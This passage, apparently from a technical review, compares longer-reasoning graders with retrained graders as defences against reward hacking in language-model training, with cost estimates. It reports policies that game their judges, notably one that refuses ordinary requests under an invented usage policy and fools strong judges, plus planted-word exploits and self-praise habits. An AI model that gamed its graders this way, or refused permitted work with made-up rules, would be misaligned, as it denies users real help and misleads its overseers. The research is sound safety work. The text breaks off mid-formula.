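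The small models needed training. TIR-Judge-Zero learned from about 26,000 labelled examples and earned the full reward only for a correct verdict in the right format, with no code errors and at most three runs. To test whether the code mattered, Xu and colleagues repeated the training with code execution disabled. These graders did worse on reasoning and instruction following but slightly better on chat and safety. Tools can thus correct errors caused by too little checking when a program can do the check, but they help little in deciding whether an essay is insightful.

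### The same grader at two effort levels

*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* comes closest to isolating effort. In this 2026 paper, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked language models to estimate how close an agent was to its goal after each action. The agents carried out tasks in five text-based environments, including household chores, online shopping and stacking blocks. For each sequence of actions, the team calculated the error as

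error = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between estimated and true progress. A perfect grader has an error of 0, and one whose estimates are unrelated to progress has an error of about 0.71.

On this task, turning thinking on made Qwen3-14B much more accurate. Its average error fell from 0.424 to 0.349, which corresponds to a rise in correlation from about 0.64 to 0.76. Going from low to medium effort made almost no difference for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, whose average error was 0.324 at low effort and 0.322 at medium. Both correspond to a correlation of about 0.79. These are different models, so the two results don't form a single curve of error against thinking time.

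How the grader used its tokens mattered more than the effort level. Shen and colleagues also had gpt-oss-20b list the relevant objects and their properties in the current situation and in the goal, and had a second small model measure how well the two lists matched. At the same medium effort, this reduced the error from 0.322 to 0.297.

### Why accuracy on fixed answers is not enough

The answers in these accuracy tests did not come from a policy that had trained against the grader. Shen and colleagues, for instance, used sequences of expert and random actions. A grader can do well on such a test and still fail in training, as the frozen reward model in the Cooper experiments did. In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues also warn that accuracy on such tests may not match performance in reinforcement learning.

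Even high accuracy on one fixed set does not reliably predict high accuracy on another. Skywork-Reward, a 27-billion-parameter reward model, scores 94.3% on RewardBench, higher than any RRM. Guo and colleagues also had it choose among 32 answers to science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and it picked a correct one only 55.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for RRM-32B. Skywork-Reward also did badly on simple pairs from the same subjects, so the type of question probably explains most of the difference.

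Choosing among 32 answers puts some pressure on the grader, because the answers it overrates are more likely to be chosen. RRM-32B still performed well, and taking the majority of five verdicts per comparison raised its score to 79.7%. But the pressure is mild, because picking one of 32 samples can make an answer at most 32 times as likely as before. The KL divergence therefore cannot exceed log 32, or about 3.5, whereas it passed 200 for some of Wolf and colleagues' policies.

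The voting results suggest that extra verdicts would make the reward in training less noisy but prevent few exploits, because the errors that remain after 16 or 32 verdicts are consistent. Longer reasoning has a better chance of preventing exploits, since it can lead the grader to notice something new, but none of these four grader studies measured whether more thinking makes the same grader harder to mislead.

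One way to test whether longer thinking catches exploits would be to train a policy against a grader at low effort, collect the answers the grader overrates, and have the grader score them again at higher effort. If the scores fell towards those of a reference judge, longer thinking would have caught those exploits. A policy trained against the high-effort grader from the start might still find others.

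## What happens when a model is trained against a grader that thinks longer

Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, a different team from the one at DeepSeek, trained some policies against judges that reasoned before scoring and others against judges that did not. The most striking scores came from policies that had learned to mislead the reference judge as well.

### Small judges that imitate a large one

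The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model whose written reasoning developers can read. At high effort, it scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the team used these scores to train smaller judges based on Qwen3 models. Gao and colleagues had likewise used their large reward model both to provide the training labels and to serve as the reference judge.

The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, trained in two stages. They first learned to reproduce the reference judge's reasoning along with its score, a step called distillation. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of −1 for an invalid score and otherwise

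1 − (predicted score − reference score)² / 81

A judge that predicts 5 when the reference score is 8 therefore earns 1 − 9/81, or about 0.89. The second stage, reinforcement learning, mainly taught the judges to format their output properly. After distillation, 5–10% of their outputs were malformed, for example because the text never ended, and the second stage cut that to under 1%.

The team then measured static agreement on 738 answers, using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

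alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Disagreement here means the squared difference between two scores. On the team's 100-point scale, an agreement of 90 means a judge disagrees with the reference judge a tenth as much as it would by chance.

Finally, the team used the judges to train three policies, built from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. None of the policies reasoned before answering. The reward was the average of all ten possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. For example, a judge that put 60% on a mark of 7 and 40% on 8 gave a reward of 7.4. This averaging allowed finer distinctions between answers than whole marks would. The reference judge scored the policies on 1,000 prompts outside their training set.

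### Reasoning alone was not enough

Policies overoptimised against non-reasoning judges of every size, though this happened later with the larger ones. Policies trained against the distilled reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters also ended with nearly full marks from their own judge, but their scores from the reference judge kept rising too. Their progress was fairly slow until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster.

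Other reasoning judges did not have the same effect. Policies trained against a distilled 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge still declined, though they peaked higher and declined less than those trained against its non-reasoning counterpart. The team also trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, using the reference judge's scores but not its reasoning. Policies exploited these judges much as they had exploited the non-reasoning ones.

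The study's closest test of giving an existing grader time to think was a run with an unmodified Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode. The scores it gave the policies rose quickly, but their scores from the reference judge improved only modestly. The study included no matching run with the model's reasoning switched off, so it is unclear how much the thinking added. The strong results depended on training the grader with gpt-oss-120b's judgments.

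Another experiment gave a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge the reference judge's standards but not its reasoning. The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the smaller judge used it both while learning to grade and while grading the policies. The rubrics raised the trained judge's agreement with the reference judge from 87.8 to 89.7, and that of an unmodified Qwen3-14B from 41.7 to 60.9, but policies still exploited the trained judge.

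### Three levels of reasoning effort

To study the effect of reasoning effort, the team had the reference judge rescore the training answers at low and medium effort. They then distilled a separate 8-billion-parameter judge from the reasoning it wrote at each effort level.

| Effort | Average thinking tokens | Agreement | Training examples | Policies according to the reference judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
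| Low | 43 | 79.9 | about 125,000 | overoptimised most severely |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 | about 165,000 | stronger, especially the Qwen2.5 policy |
| High | 982 | 89.3 | about 164,000 | strongest on average, with scores still rising late in training |

Policies also took longer to earn high scores from the medium-effort judge than from the low-effort one. Increasing the judge's thinking from 43 to 200 tokens raised agreement by about six points, and increasing it from 200 to 982 added about three more. The second increase still made a difference in training, since policies trained against the medium-effort judge did not on average match those trained against the high-effort one.

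These results favour longer reasoning, but each row is a separately trained judge rather than one fixed grader given more time to think, and the judges differed in more than reasoning length. The low-effort judge had about a quarter fewer training examples than the high-effort one because the team dropped every example on which the reference judge's low-effort score differed from its high-effort score. This probably removed many of the harder cases.

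The reference judge also evaluated the policies at high effort. The high-effort judge had therefore learned the kind of reasoning later used to evaluate its policy, while the other two had learned shorter versions. This similarity may explain part of the high-effort judge's advantage. A cleaner test would use a single judge, trained in advance to reason at several lengths, and change only its thinking limit between runs.

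### What the high-scoring answers contained

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. The policy declined ordinary requests and added text that made declining look correct. In the published example, the reference judge gave the maximum score to an answer that did nothing the user had asked for.

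The judge's instructions already told it to check for manipulative answers and treat them as very poor, because preliminary runs had produced such answers. After discovering the new strategy, the team changed the format, structure and content of the instructions and added rules aimed at it. The reference judge still failed to detect it, even though OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-120b to resist instructions hidden in text.

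This failure doesn't clearly belong to any of the three sources of grader error. The judge had a suitable standard and enough room to apply it, but in the published example its reasoning starts from the answer's false account of the task and is otherwise sensible. More reasoning of that kind would still rest on the same false premise.

The usual comparison of the training judge's score with the reference judge's score would not have revealed the problem either, because both were rising. The sudden acceleration late in training was a warning sign, and Liu and colleagues took it to mean that the policies had probably found an effective strategy. They do not report when the misleading answers first appeared, so the earlier, slower gains may have been genuine.

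The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training and served as the judge for Arena-Hard-2.0. This benchmark, the set of difficult requests from the CARE experiments, compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, which scores 50 by definition. The table includes a second Llama policy, which the team trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
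|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama policy, pairwise 8B reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama policy, single-answer 4B reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |

An 8-billion-parameter policy that refused ordinary requests scored higher for writing on this benchmark than Gemini 2.5, one of the leading models of 2025. The Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 policies scored lower, which the team attributes to their different starting models.

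The pairwise judge rewarded each answer according to how many of the seven other answers to the same prompt it beat. On a fixed test, the reasoning version agreed with the reference judge on 94.8% of pairs and the non-reasoning version on 90.0%. As before, only the policy trained against the reasoning version did well with the reference judge, and it did so with misleading answers, though of a different kind. The scores in the table are corrected for style. Without that correction, this policy scored 99.2 and 97.2 on the two parts of the benchmark, higher than o3 on both.

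### Static agreement did not rank the judges

The next table sorts six of the single-answer judges, all trained on the reference judge's scores, by their agreement with that judge on fixed answers.

| Judge | Agreement | Did policies keep gaining with the reference judge? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | no |
| 8B, distilled reasoning | 89.3 | yes |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | no |
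| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | no |
| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.9 | yes |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.1 | no |

A developer who chose the judge with the highest agreement would have picked one that led to overoptimisation. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed in agreement by less than a point, yet the policies trained against them ended up with very different scores. One reason may be that the fixed answers, which other models had written, contained few of the exploits that the policies later found.

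The judges in the "yes" rows had all learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that such detailed supervision can matter more than supervision on the final score alone. The misleading answers suggest a less favourable explanation, that a judge trained to reason like the reference judge also acquires its blind spots. Answers that mislead the small judge then tend to mislead the large one too, and the policy's score rises with both. The rubric result fits this explanation, because a rubric conveys the reference judge's criteria but not the reasoning that leads it to abandon them.

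The success against GPT-4.1 suggests that copied blind spots do not fully explain the result, since no judge in the study had learned from that model. A reasoning judge may block the simpler exploits and leave only those that also work on strong models. A "yes" in the table means only that the reference judge detected no exploitation, so the grader may still have been exploited.

Static accuracy can still be informative when the judges are similar. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school mathematics against unmodified judges that gave a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were usually misled less by the end. The rank correlation was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

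Individual judges departed from this trend. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B were almost equally good at telling the smaller policy's right answers from its wrong ones. Training then raised the Qwen judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers 82% of the way from its original level to 100%, and the Llama judge's 67% of the way. Each pairing had only two to four runs, and an AI agent ran the experiments and drafted the paper under Wang's direction. Wang limits the result to judges that have not been fine-tuned, because Huang and colleagues found that policies exploited even the more accurate mathematics verifiers, especially fine-tuned ones.

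### Judges from other model families

Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that another developer's model would not have. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether answers that mislead one model family also mislead another, using school mathematics because a program can check the final result. A Qwen3-4B model wrote answers, judged them itself without seeing the correct result, and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

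Zhou then gave the answers to other judges. The table shows how many of the wrong answers each one accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| One judge from each family, all accepting | 43.8% | 55.2% |

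Every judge became easier to mislead, including those not used to provide the training reward. The Llama judge changed least. When judges from three model families had to agree, they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and using their unanimous verdict as the training reward did not solve the problem.

Zhou deliberately kept the policy's accuracy low by making it answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. When the policy could reason, it got 76–88% of the problems right before training. In that setting, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's true accuracy was only 9 to 13 percentage points, because there were fewer wrong answers for the judge to accept.

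What did help was changing the order in which the judge worked. Suppose a judge settles on its own answer before considering the policy's and accepts only an exact match. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake independently, so

P(accepts | answer is wrong) ≤ 1 − (judge's own accuracy on those problems)

In Zhou's test this limit was about 7%. When prompted to rework the problem and compare results, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, about ten times the limit, which suggests that its working followed the answer it was shown. When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, with the policy's answer still in view, the rate fell to 1.2%. With this procedure as the training reward, the judge accepted no wrong answers during self-training.

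So how a judge uses its tokens can matter more than an instruction to work carefully. But the guarantee depends on exact matching, which isn't possible for essays and advice. Arena-Hard already instructs the judge to write its own answer to hard prompts before comparing the two candidates. GPT-4.1 had this instruction and still preferred the pairwise policy's misleading answers.

### When the policy reasons too

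Liu and colleagues used a judge that reasoned and a policy that did not. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, instead trained policies to reason before answering and had an ordinary reward model score only the final answer.

They planted a flaw in the reward to test whether such policies exploit a grader sooner. Any answer containing the word "absolutely" gained 6.81 points, half a standard deviation of the reward model's scores. They trained a reasoning and a non-reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B for 100 steps and counted the sampled answers that contained the word.

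| Training step | Non-reasoning policy | Reasoning policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The reasoning policy adopted the exploit about 30 steps earlier than the other policy, even though it started with fewer examples to learn from. Both ended up using it almost every time. With the team's usual eight answers per prompt, and assuming the word appeared independently in each answer, about 8% of the reasoning policy's groups of answers would have contained the word at first, compared with 22% for the other policy. In the planted-bias experiments of Wang, Hao and colleagues, by contrast, policies seemed less likely to adopt rare features.

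The paper does not explain the difference in speed. Perhaps reasoning gives the policy a place to plan the tone of an answer, so one change in that planning affects many prompts. The difference could also be partly chance, since the paper used one starting model and reported no repeat runs. If it is real, developers have less time to catch an exploit when the policy reasons. Here, the share of affected answers rose from 15% to 96% in 30 steps.

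Bhaskar and colleagues also looked for habits that appeared without a planted bonus. The figures below are changes from before to after reinforcement learning.

| Feature of the answers | Non-reasoning policy | Reasoning policy |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +166 words | +170 words |
| Bullet points per answer | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Ends by inviting further conversation | +17.6 points | +23.2 points |
| Praises itself | +11.4 points | +21.7 points |

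The reasoning policy relied less on bullet points and more on self-praise and closing invitations. These features may not always be exploits, but self-praise adds nothing for the user, so its increase suggests that the reward model scores it too highly.

Not all of the reasoning policy's higher score came from such habits. The policy averaged 35.4 on three chat benchmarks, versus 32.1 for the non-reasoning policy. In a blind human comparison, its answer ranked higher on 31 of 50 prompts. That agrees with the benchmarks, although chance alone would give one policy or the other a lead at least this large about 12% of the time.

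On a creative-writing benchmark, reasoning hurt the policy less when it trained against a better grader. Reasoning lowered the score by 7.9 points with ArmoRM, a weaker reward model, by 3.3 with the standard one and by 1.8 with a stronger one. One would expect this if reasoning makes a policy better at exploiting weak graders. On a general-knowledge test, however, the largest loss from reasoning, also 7.9 points, came with the strongest reward model.

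## What each approach costs

A developer pays for each retraining once, no matter how many answers the grader then scores, but pays for longer thinking on every answer. Which approach costs less depends mainly on how many answers the grader must score during the run and how often it needs retraining.

### Two cost formulas

The cost of refreshing is

n × (ℓ + r + c)

where n is the number of refreshes in the run. For each refresh, ℓ is the cost of the new labels, r is the cost of retraining the grader, and c is the cost of checking the new version before using it. Rewriting a rubric makes r zero but can still be expensive, as with CARE, whose comparisons made each training step 41% longer.

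The cost of longer thinking is

v × t × p

where v is the number of verdicts in the run, t is the number of extra thinking tokens per verdict, and p is the price per token. To find v, multiply the number of steps by the prompts per step and the answers per prompt. If the judge checks each criterion of a rubric separately, multiply by the number of criteria too. With majority voting, t includes all the tokens in the additional verdicts.

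The two costs are equal when the number of refreshes is

n* = v t p / (ℓ + r + c)

Refreshing is cheaper if the run needs fewer than n* refreshes. A longer run raises n*, but it may also need more refreshes because the policy has more time to find exploits. If the developer refreshes at regular intervals, both costs grow in proportion to the run's length, so which approach is cheaper depends on the interval, not on the length.

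### Serving a reasoning judge or retraining it

Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale trained each policy on 32 Nvidia A100 GPUs and used another 32 to run the reasoning judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so running the judge used about 32 × 120 = 3,840 GPU-hours, as much as training the policy.

Training a reasoning judge took two stages. In the first, the judge learned to imitate the reference judge. Each pass through the data took about 10 hours on eight GPUs, and two or three passes gave the best results, for a total of about 160–240 GPU-hours. The second stage, reinforcement learning, took about 20 hours per 100 steps on 32 GPUs. It produced the best judges after 100–200 steps, or about 640–1,280 GPU-hours.

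Both stages of retraining together took 800–1,520 GPU-hours. Serving the judge for one run therefore used about as many GPU-hours as 2.5 to 5 full retrainings, or one retraining every 250 to 475 steps.

That range applies to retraining a grader that reasons. A developer who retrained the grader instead of giving it more thinking time could use a non-reasoning one, which needed only one or two passes through the data and no reinforcement learning.

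| What the developer retrains | GPU-hours per retraining | Retrainings for 3,840 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judge, both stages | 800–1,520 | 2.5–4.8 |
| Reasoning judge, first stage only | 160–240 | 16–24 |
| Non-reasoning judge | 80–160 | 24–48 |

The last row is based on 10 hours per pass for both kinds of judge. That figure is probably too high for non-reasoning judges, because their training examples contain no reasoning text. Liu and colleagues kept every judge fixed during policy training, so they didn't test whether 24 refreshes would have worked as well as longer thinking.

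The second stage accounted for roughly three-quarters or more of the training cost, but it mainly taught the judge to format its output, so it can be skipped, as in the middle row. Without that stage, though, some malformed verdicts run on until they reach the judge's limit of 4,096 tokens, about four times the average length of its reasoning.

### Tokens per verdict

The GPU figures do not show how much of the serving compute went to thinking. Estimating that requires the number of verdicts per step. Liu and colleagues report a global batch size of 1,024 with eight samples per prompt, but the 1,024 could count either prompts or answers. They used the verl training library, whose documentation gives the number of answers as the batch size multiplied by the samples per prompt. On that reading, each step needed 8,192 verdicts and the whole run about 9.8 million.

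The timing supports this reading. At 982 tokens per verdict, each judge GPU would have generated about 700 tokens per second. If the batch size counted answers, the rate would have been only about 87 tokens per second, which is slow for a GPU that grades many answers at once.

The next table scales the average thinking length at each effort level up to the full run. Token prices vary by model and provider, so the last column gives the cost for every $0.10 charged per million tokens.

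| Effort | Tokens per verdict | Tokens in the run | Cost per $0.10 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 0.42 billion | $42 |
| Medium | 200 | 1.97 billion | $197 |
| High | 982 | 9.65 billion | $965 |

Raising effort from low to medium adds about 1.5 billion tokens, and raising it from medium to high adds another 7.7 billion. The second increase used roughly nine times as many tokens per point of static agreement gained, though agreement predicted training results poorly in this study.

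The high-effort judge wrote 23 times as many thinking tokens as the low-effort one, but its total cost would be less than 23 times as high, because the judge must also read the instructions, the prompt and the answer at any effort level.

### What the break-even estimate leaves out

The estimate of 2.5 to 5 full retrainings attributes all of the judge's serving time to thinking. But a non-reasoning judge would also need GPUs, and a developer pays for reserved servers even when they are idle while the policy writes its answers. If a non-reasoning judge had needed eight GPUs instead of 32, thinking would have added 2,880 GPU-hours, equal to 1.9 to 3.6 retrainings.

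The estimate also leaves out labelling. If the reference judge wrote 982 tokens for each of its roughly 164,000 labels, as the judge trained to imitate it did, labelling took about 160 million tokens. That is a sixtieth of what the smaller judge would have written during one policy run, but a larger model usually needs more compute per token. If it needed ten times as much, relabelling everything would add the equivalent of about 640 GPU-hours to each retraining and lower the break-even point to between 1.8 and 2.7. Human labellers would need about 5,500 hours to produce the same number of labels at two minutes per example.

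Few refreshes would need that many labels. InternLM2's developers patched individual exploits with 20 to 100 pairs of answers. At the speed of Liu and colleagues' first training stage, one pass through 100 pairs would take about six minutes on a single GPU. For a patch that small, finding the exploit and checking the new grader would probably take longer than the retraining.

### A judge that writes nothing

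A developer can also reduce the computation each verdict needs by having the judge generate no text. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. For each criterion in a rubric, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model processes the question, the answer and the criterion. The probe converts the activations at the last token into a probability that the answer meets the criterion. The reward is the weighted average of these probabilities.

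Training changes only the probe, not the language model. GPT-4o provided the labels, which are 3,766 verdicts on criteria across 500 answers. They cost about $2.43, or half a cent per answer, at the prices when the team built the dataset.

Xie and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions with this probe as the grader. They separately trained the same policy with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge that wrote out its verdicts. GPT-4o then scored both trained policies on 100 new questions. The untrained policy had scored 0.232.

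| | Probe, 1.7B | Written verdicts, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Total judge time | 2.3 hours | 25.0 hours |
| Length of the training run | 8 h 52 min | 11 h 12 min |
| Policy's final score | 0.643 | 0.594 |

The written verdicts took 10.7 times as much judge time as the probe, but switching to the probe shortened the run by only 21%, because many judge calls ran at the same time and the policy still had to write its answers and update its weights. Saving judge time therefore cuts a developer's bill proportionally only if the developer pays for the judge separately.

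The comparison judge did not think before answering, so the study does not show that thinking is a waste of money. The judge was instructed to output 1 or 0 with no explanation. It also had nearly five times as many parameters as the probe's model, so some of the time difference came from its size. Unlike the judge, the probe was trained on labels from GPT-4o, which later scored the policies.

The probe's lead in policy quality is also uncertain. The 95% intervals for the two scores, 0.573–0.708 and 0.523–0.662, overlap, and they reflect only the choice of test questions. Xie and colleagues report one run per grader. They also tried probes on three other sizes of Qwen3, and all three produced worse policies than the written verdicts did:

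| Grader | Final score of its policy |
|---|---|
| Probe, 0.6B | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7B | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4B | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8B | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts, 8B | 0.594 |

Choosing the best of four probes after seeing these scores favours the probe method. The 4B and 8B probes had agreed with GPT-4o slightly better than the 1.7B probe on fixed answers, so a developer could not have used that agreement to pick the best probe for training. The 8B probe probably failed partly because it gave almost every answer full marks late in training. In all eight groups the team examined, every answer scored above 0.95, which left GRPO with almost no differences to learn from.

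The 1.7B probe may also have scored answers too high. Its average reward in the eight groups examined was 0.91, well above the 0.643 that GPT-4o gave its policy. The two figures come from different questions, so the gap doesn't prove that the policy exploited the probe.

Probes could make refreshing the grader much cheaper, since new labels would cost a few dollars and only a small classifier would need retraining. Xie and colleagues kept each probe fixed during policy training, so nobody has tested this. Like the reward model in Gauthier and colleagues' Llama experiment, a probe cannot learn new features.

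In a run as small as this experiment, longer thinking would take less compute than retraining the judge. The experiment graded about 25,600 answers, compared with 9.8 million in the runs of Liu and colleagues. Its science rubrics averaged about 7.5 criteria, so a judge that spent 982 tokens on each criterion would have written about 190 million tokens. At the speed estimated for Liu and colleagues' judge, that would take around 75 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of the compute needed to fully retrain their judge once.

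### Comparing answers in pairs

The number of verdicts rises quickly when a judge compares every pair of answers instead of scoring each answer separately. A group of k answers contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Eight answers therefore require 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, whereas scoring them separately takes eight verdicts.

Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long on the same hardware, so they did not run larger experiments with it. At that rate, 1,200 steps would take about 720 hours, and serving the judge would use about 23,000 GPU-hours. The same money would pay for 15 to 29 full retrainings, assuming a pairwise judge costs as much to train as a single-answer one.

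A developer can avoid most of these comparisons. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model for English and eight Indian languages. In one experiment, the policy generated 16 answers to each prompt, enough to form 120 pairs. The team arranged the answers in a ring and had the judge compare only neighbours, which took 16 comparisons per prompt. Each answer appeared once in first position and once in second, which balances any preference the judge has for one position.

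The saving grows with group size because a ring needs only one comparison per answer. But each answer is compared with only two others, so a mediocre answer can win both comparisons if its neighbours are poor. This judge also gave each answer a helpfulness score, which may reduce the problem. Raj and colleagues give no results for a run with all 120 pairs, so the shortcut's effect on the policy is unknown.

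Raj and colleagues' judge had to prefer one answer in every comparison, so some answers in each group always scored higher than others. Pass-or-fail graders, by contrast, can give a whole group the same score. When the team sent 30% of their prompts to automatic pass-or-fail checkers, all 16 answers passed or all failed in 35–49% of those groups. The training software discarded these groups and often had to generate another batch, so each step took 2.27 times as long as with the judge alone, even though the checkers needed little compute.

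### Delays, changed scales and repeated checks

Human labels can take days or weeks to arrive, and InternLM2's annotators sometimes finished too late for the next round. If a developer pauses the run to wait, the reserved GPUs sit idle. With the 64 GPUs that Liu and colleagues used, a one-day pause would waste 1,536 GPU-hours, slightly more than their most compute-intensive full retraining used. Continuing to train against the old grader avoids this waste but gives the policy more time to exploit the grader. Labels from a stronger model arrive faster, and a fixed grader with a longer thinking limit doesn't require waiting for labels at all.

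Retraining a reward model can change the scale of its scores even when it still ranks answers the same way. For example, the new version might give every answer three more points or spread its scores more widely. GRPO's normalisation removes both effects if the same version scores the whole group.

Other parts of training may still depend on the scale of the scores. If the developer subtracts a KL penalty from the score, doubling the spread of the scores halves the penalty's relative strength. Some training code also sets a minimum for the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. In one of their experiments, Raj and colleagues used a minimum of 0.05 so that tiny differences in reward would not cause large updates. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the average standard deviation within a group late in training was 0.102 for the written verdicts and 0.032 for the 1.7B probe. With a minimum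 of 0.05, a group with the probe's average spread would produce updates about two-thirds as large as it would without one.

A developer can correct for this by scoring the same saved answers with the old and new versions of the grader, then shifting and scaling the new scores so that their mean and spread match those of the old scores.

**Validating each version.** A patch for one exploit can make a grader worse at something else, so developers need to retest it on ordinary answers and earlier exploits after each refresh. Human checks take much more work than automatic tests. To check GPT-4o's labels, a member of Xie's team judged 600 criteria across 100 answers. Repeating that check for ten refreshes would take 6,000 human judgements.

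Changing a judge's thinking limit also requires testing. Raj and colleagues' judge scored 88.3 on JudgeBench, a test of judges' accuracy, but only 83.7 when they capped its output at 4,096 tokens, because it sometimes hit the cap before giving a verdict. They recommend checking how often a judge reaches a verdict within the token limit it will have during training.

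## How to choose between the two, and how to combine them

Even an inexpensive remedy is worth using only if it corrects the mistakes the grader actually makes. A developer can check this by regrading a sample of exploits. The procedure below is inferred from the evidence on grader errors, and nobody has tested the procedure itself.

### Sorting a sample of exploits

The developer first collects answers that the grader scored highly but that look bad. A good source is a checkpoint where the reference judge's score has started to fall while the grader's is still rising. The developer can also search for such answers before training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested judges on strings that a policy might produce by chance, such as gibberish or the words "Thought process:" with no work or answer after them. The judges had the same settings as in training, so the test measured the reward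 the policy would later receive.

Some suspected exploits are false alarms. Wang reports that, of 300 answers a judge had accepted and an automatic checker had marked wrong, the checker had misread 17. Arunkumar and colleagues found no damage from real grader errors that left the ranking of answers intact, so those errors don't need fixing.

The developer then sorts the remaining exploits:

1. Regrade each one with the same grader at higher effort. If the grader now rejects it, more thinking may be enough.
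2. If the grader still accepts it, ask the label source. If the label source rejects it, refresh the grader.
3. If the label source accepts it too, neither response will work until the developer finds a better label source.

One of Wang's examples probably belongs in the first group. A policy solved a word problem correctly until the last line, where it wrote 5 + 8 + 28 = 31. The judge, which gave its verdict without reasoning, accepted the answer, though redoing the sum would have exposed the error.

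Suppose a developer sorts 100 suspected exploits and gets these invented results:

| Grader at higher effort | Label source | Number | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Not asked | 30 | More thinking |
| Accepts | Rejects | 50 | Refresh the grader |
| Accepts | Accepts | 20 | Find a better label source |

The figure of 30 may overstate the benefit of longer thinking. The sample contains only answers that the grader accepted, so it includes a disproportionate number of random grading errors, some of which any second reading would catch. If the grader also rejects 12 of the 30 when it rereads them at its original effort, longer reasoning accounts for only 18. Majority voting might catch the other 12. The developer should also regrade some good answers, because a grader that rejects more of everything would look better on this test than it is.

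Refreshing may be able to address more than 50 exploits, since the developer hasn't checked the first 30 against the label source. If the label source rejects 28 of those as well, refreshing could address 78 exploits and longer thinking only 30. The break-even calculation matters mainly for the 28 that either method could catch.

Looking for patterns also helps. If 40 of the 50 exploits in the second group rely on self-praise, one new criterion or a small set of labelled pairs might fix most of them. The developer should keep some of these exploits out of the patch and use them to test the new grader. Once training resumes, the policy may find other exploits, so the developer will need to repeat the procedure with fresh answers.

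### When the label source makes the same mistake

The reasoning-judge experiment that Liu and colleagues published in March 2026 is an example of the third group. Even at high effort, the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, approved refusals that cited an invented usage policy. Retraining the smaller judges on its verdicts would have reinforced this mistake, because the training data would have labelled bad refusals as excellent answers.

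Switching to another model might not have helped, because the refusals also misled GPT-4.1. The researchers recognised the strategy when they read the answers, so people could label them instead. A few dozen labels might be enough, as with InternLM2's patches. But new instructions aimed at this strategy failed to correct gpt-oss-120b, so the developer might have to retrain the grader's weights on those labels, which Liu and colleagues did not try.

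Debate is another option when people cannot judge the answers reliably. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both sides of a debate, while a weaker, fixed model picked the winner. They measured exploitation by how far the judge's verdicts drifted from the correct answers during training, and report that debate reduced it. For example, an opponent could point out that a cited policy doesn't exist, though the weaker judge would still have to believe the opponent.

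### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no method is guaranteed to detect exploits from the training logs alone, without the extra work of consulting an outside source. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), an automatic checker grades the answers.

In this model, the grader never changes and either accepts or rejects each answer. It accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, which are the exploits. Let p be the share of answers it accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are exploits. The policy's true accuracy is p(1 − q). Training increases p but doesn't favor correct answers over exploits. If p rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while q rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the average reward goes up, but accuracy falls from 0.42 to 0.40.

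Moya and colleagues show that the exploit share q grows at a given point in training exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

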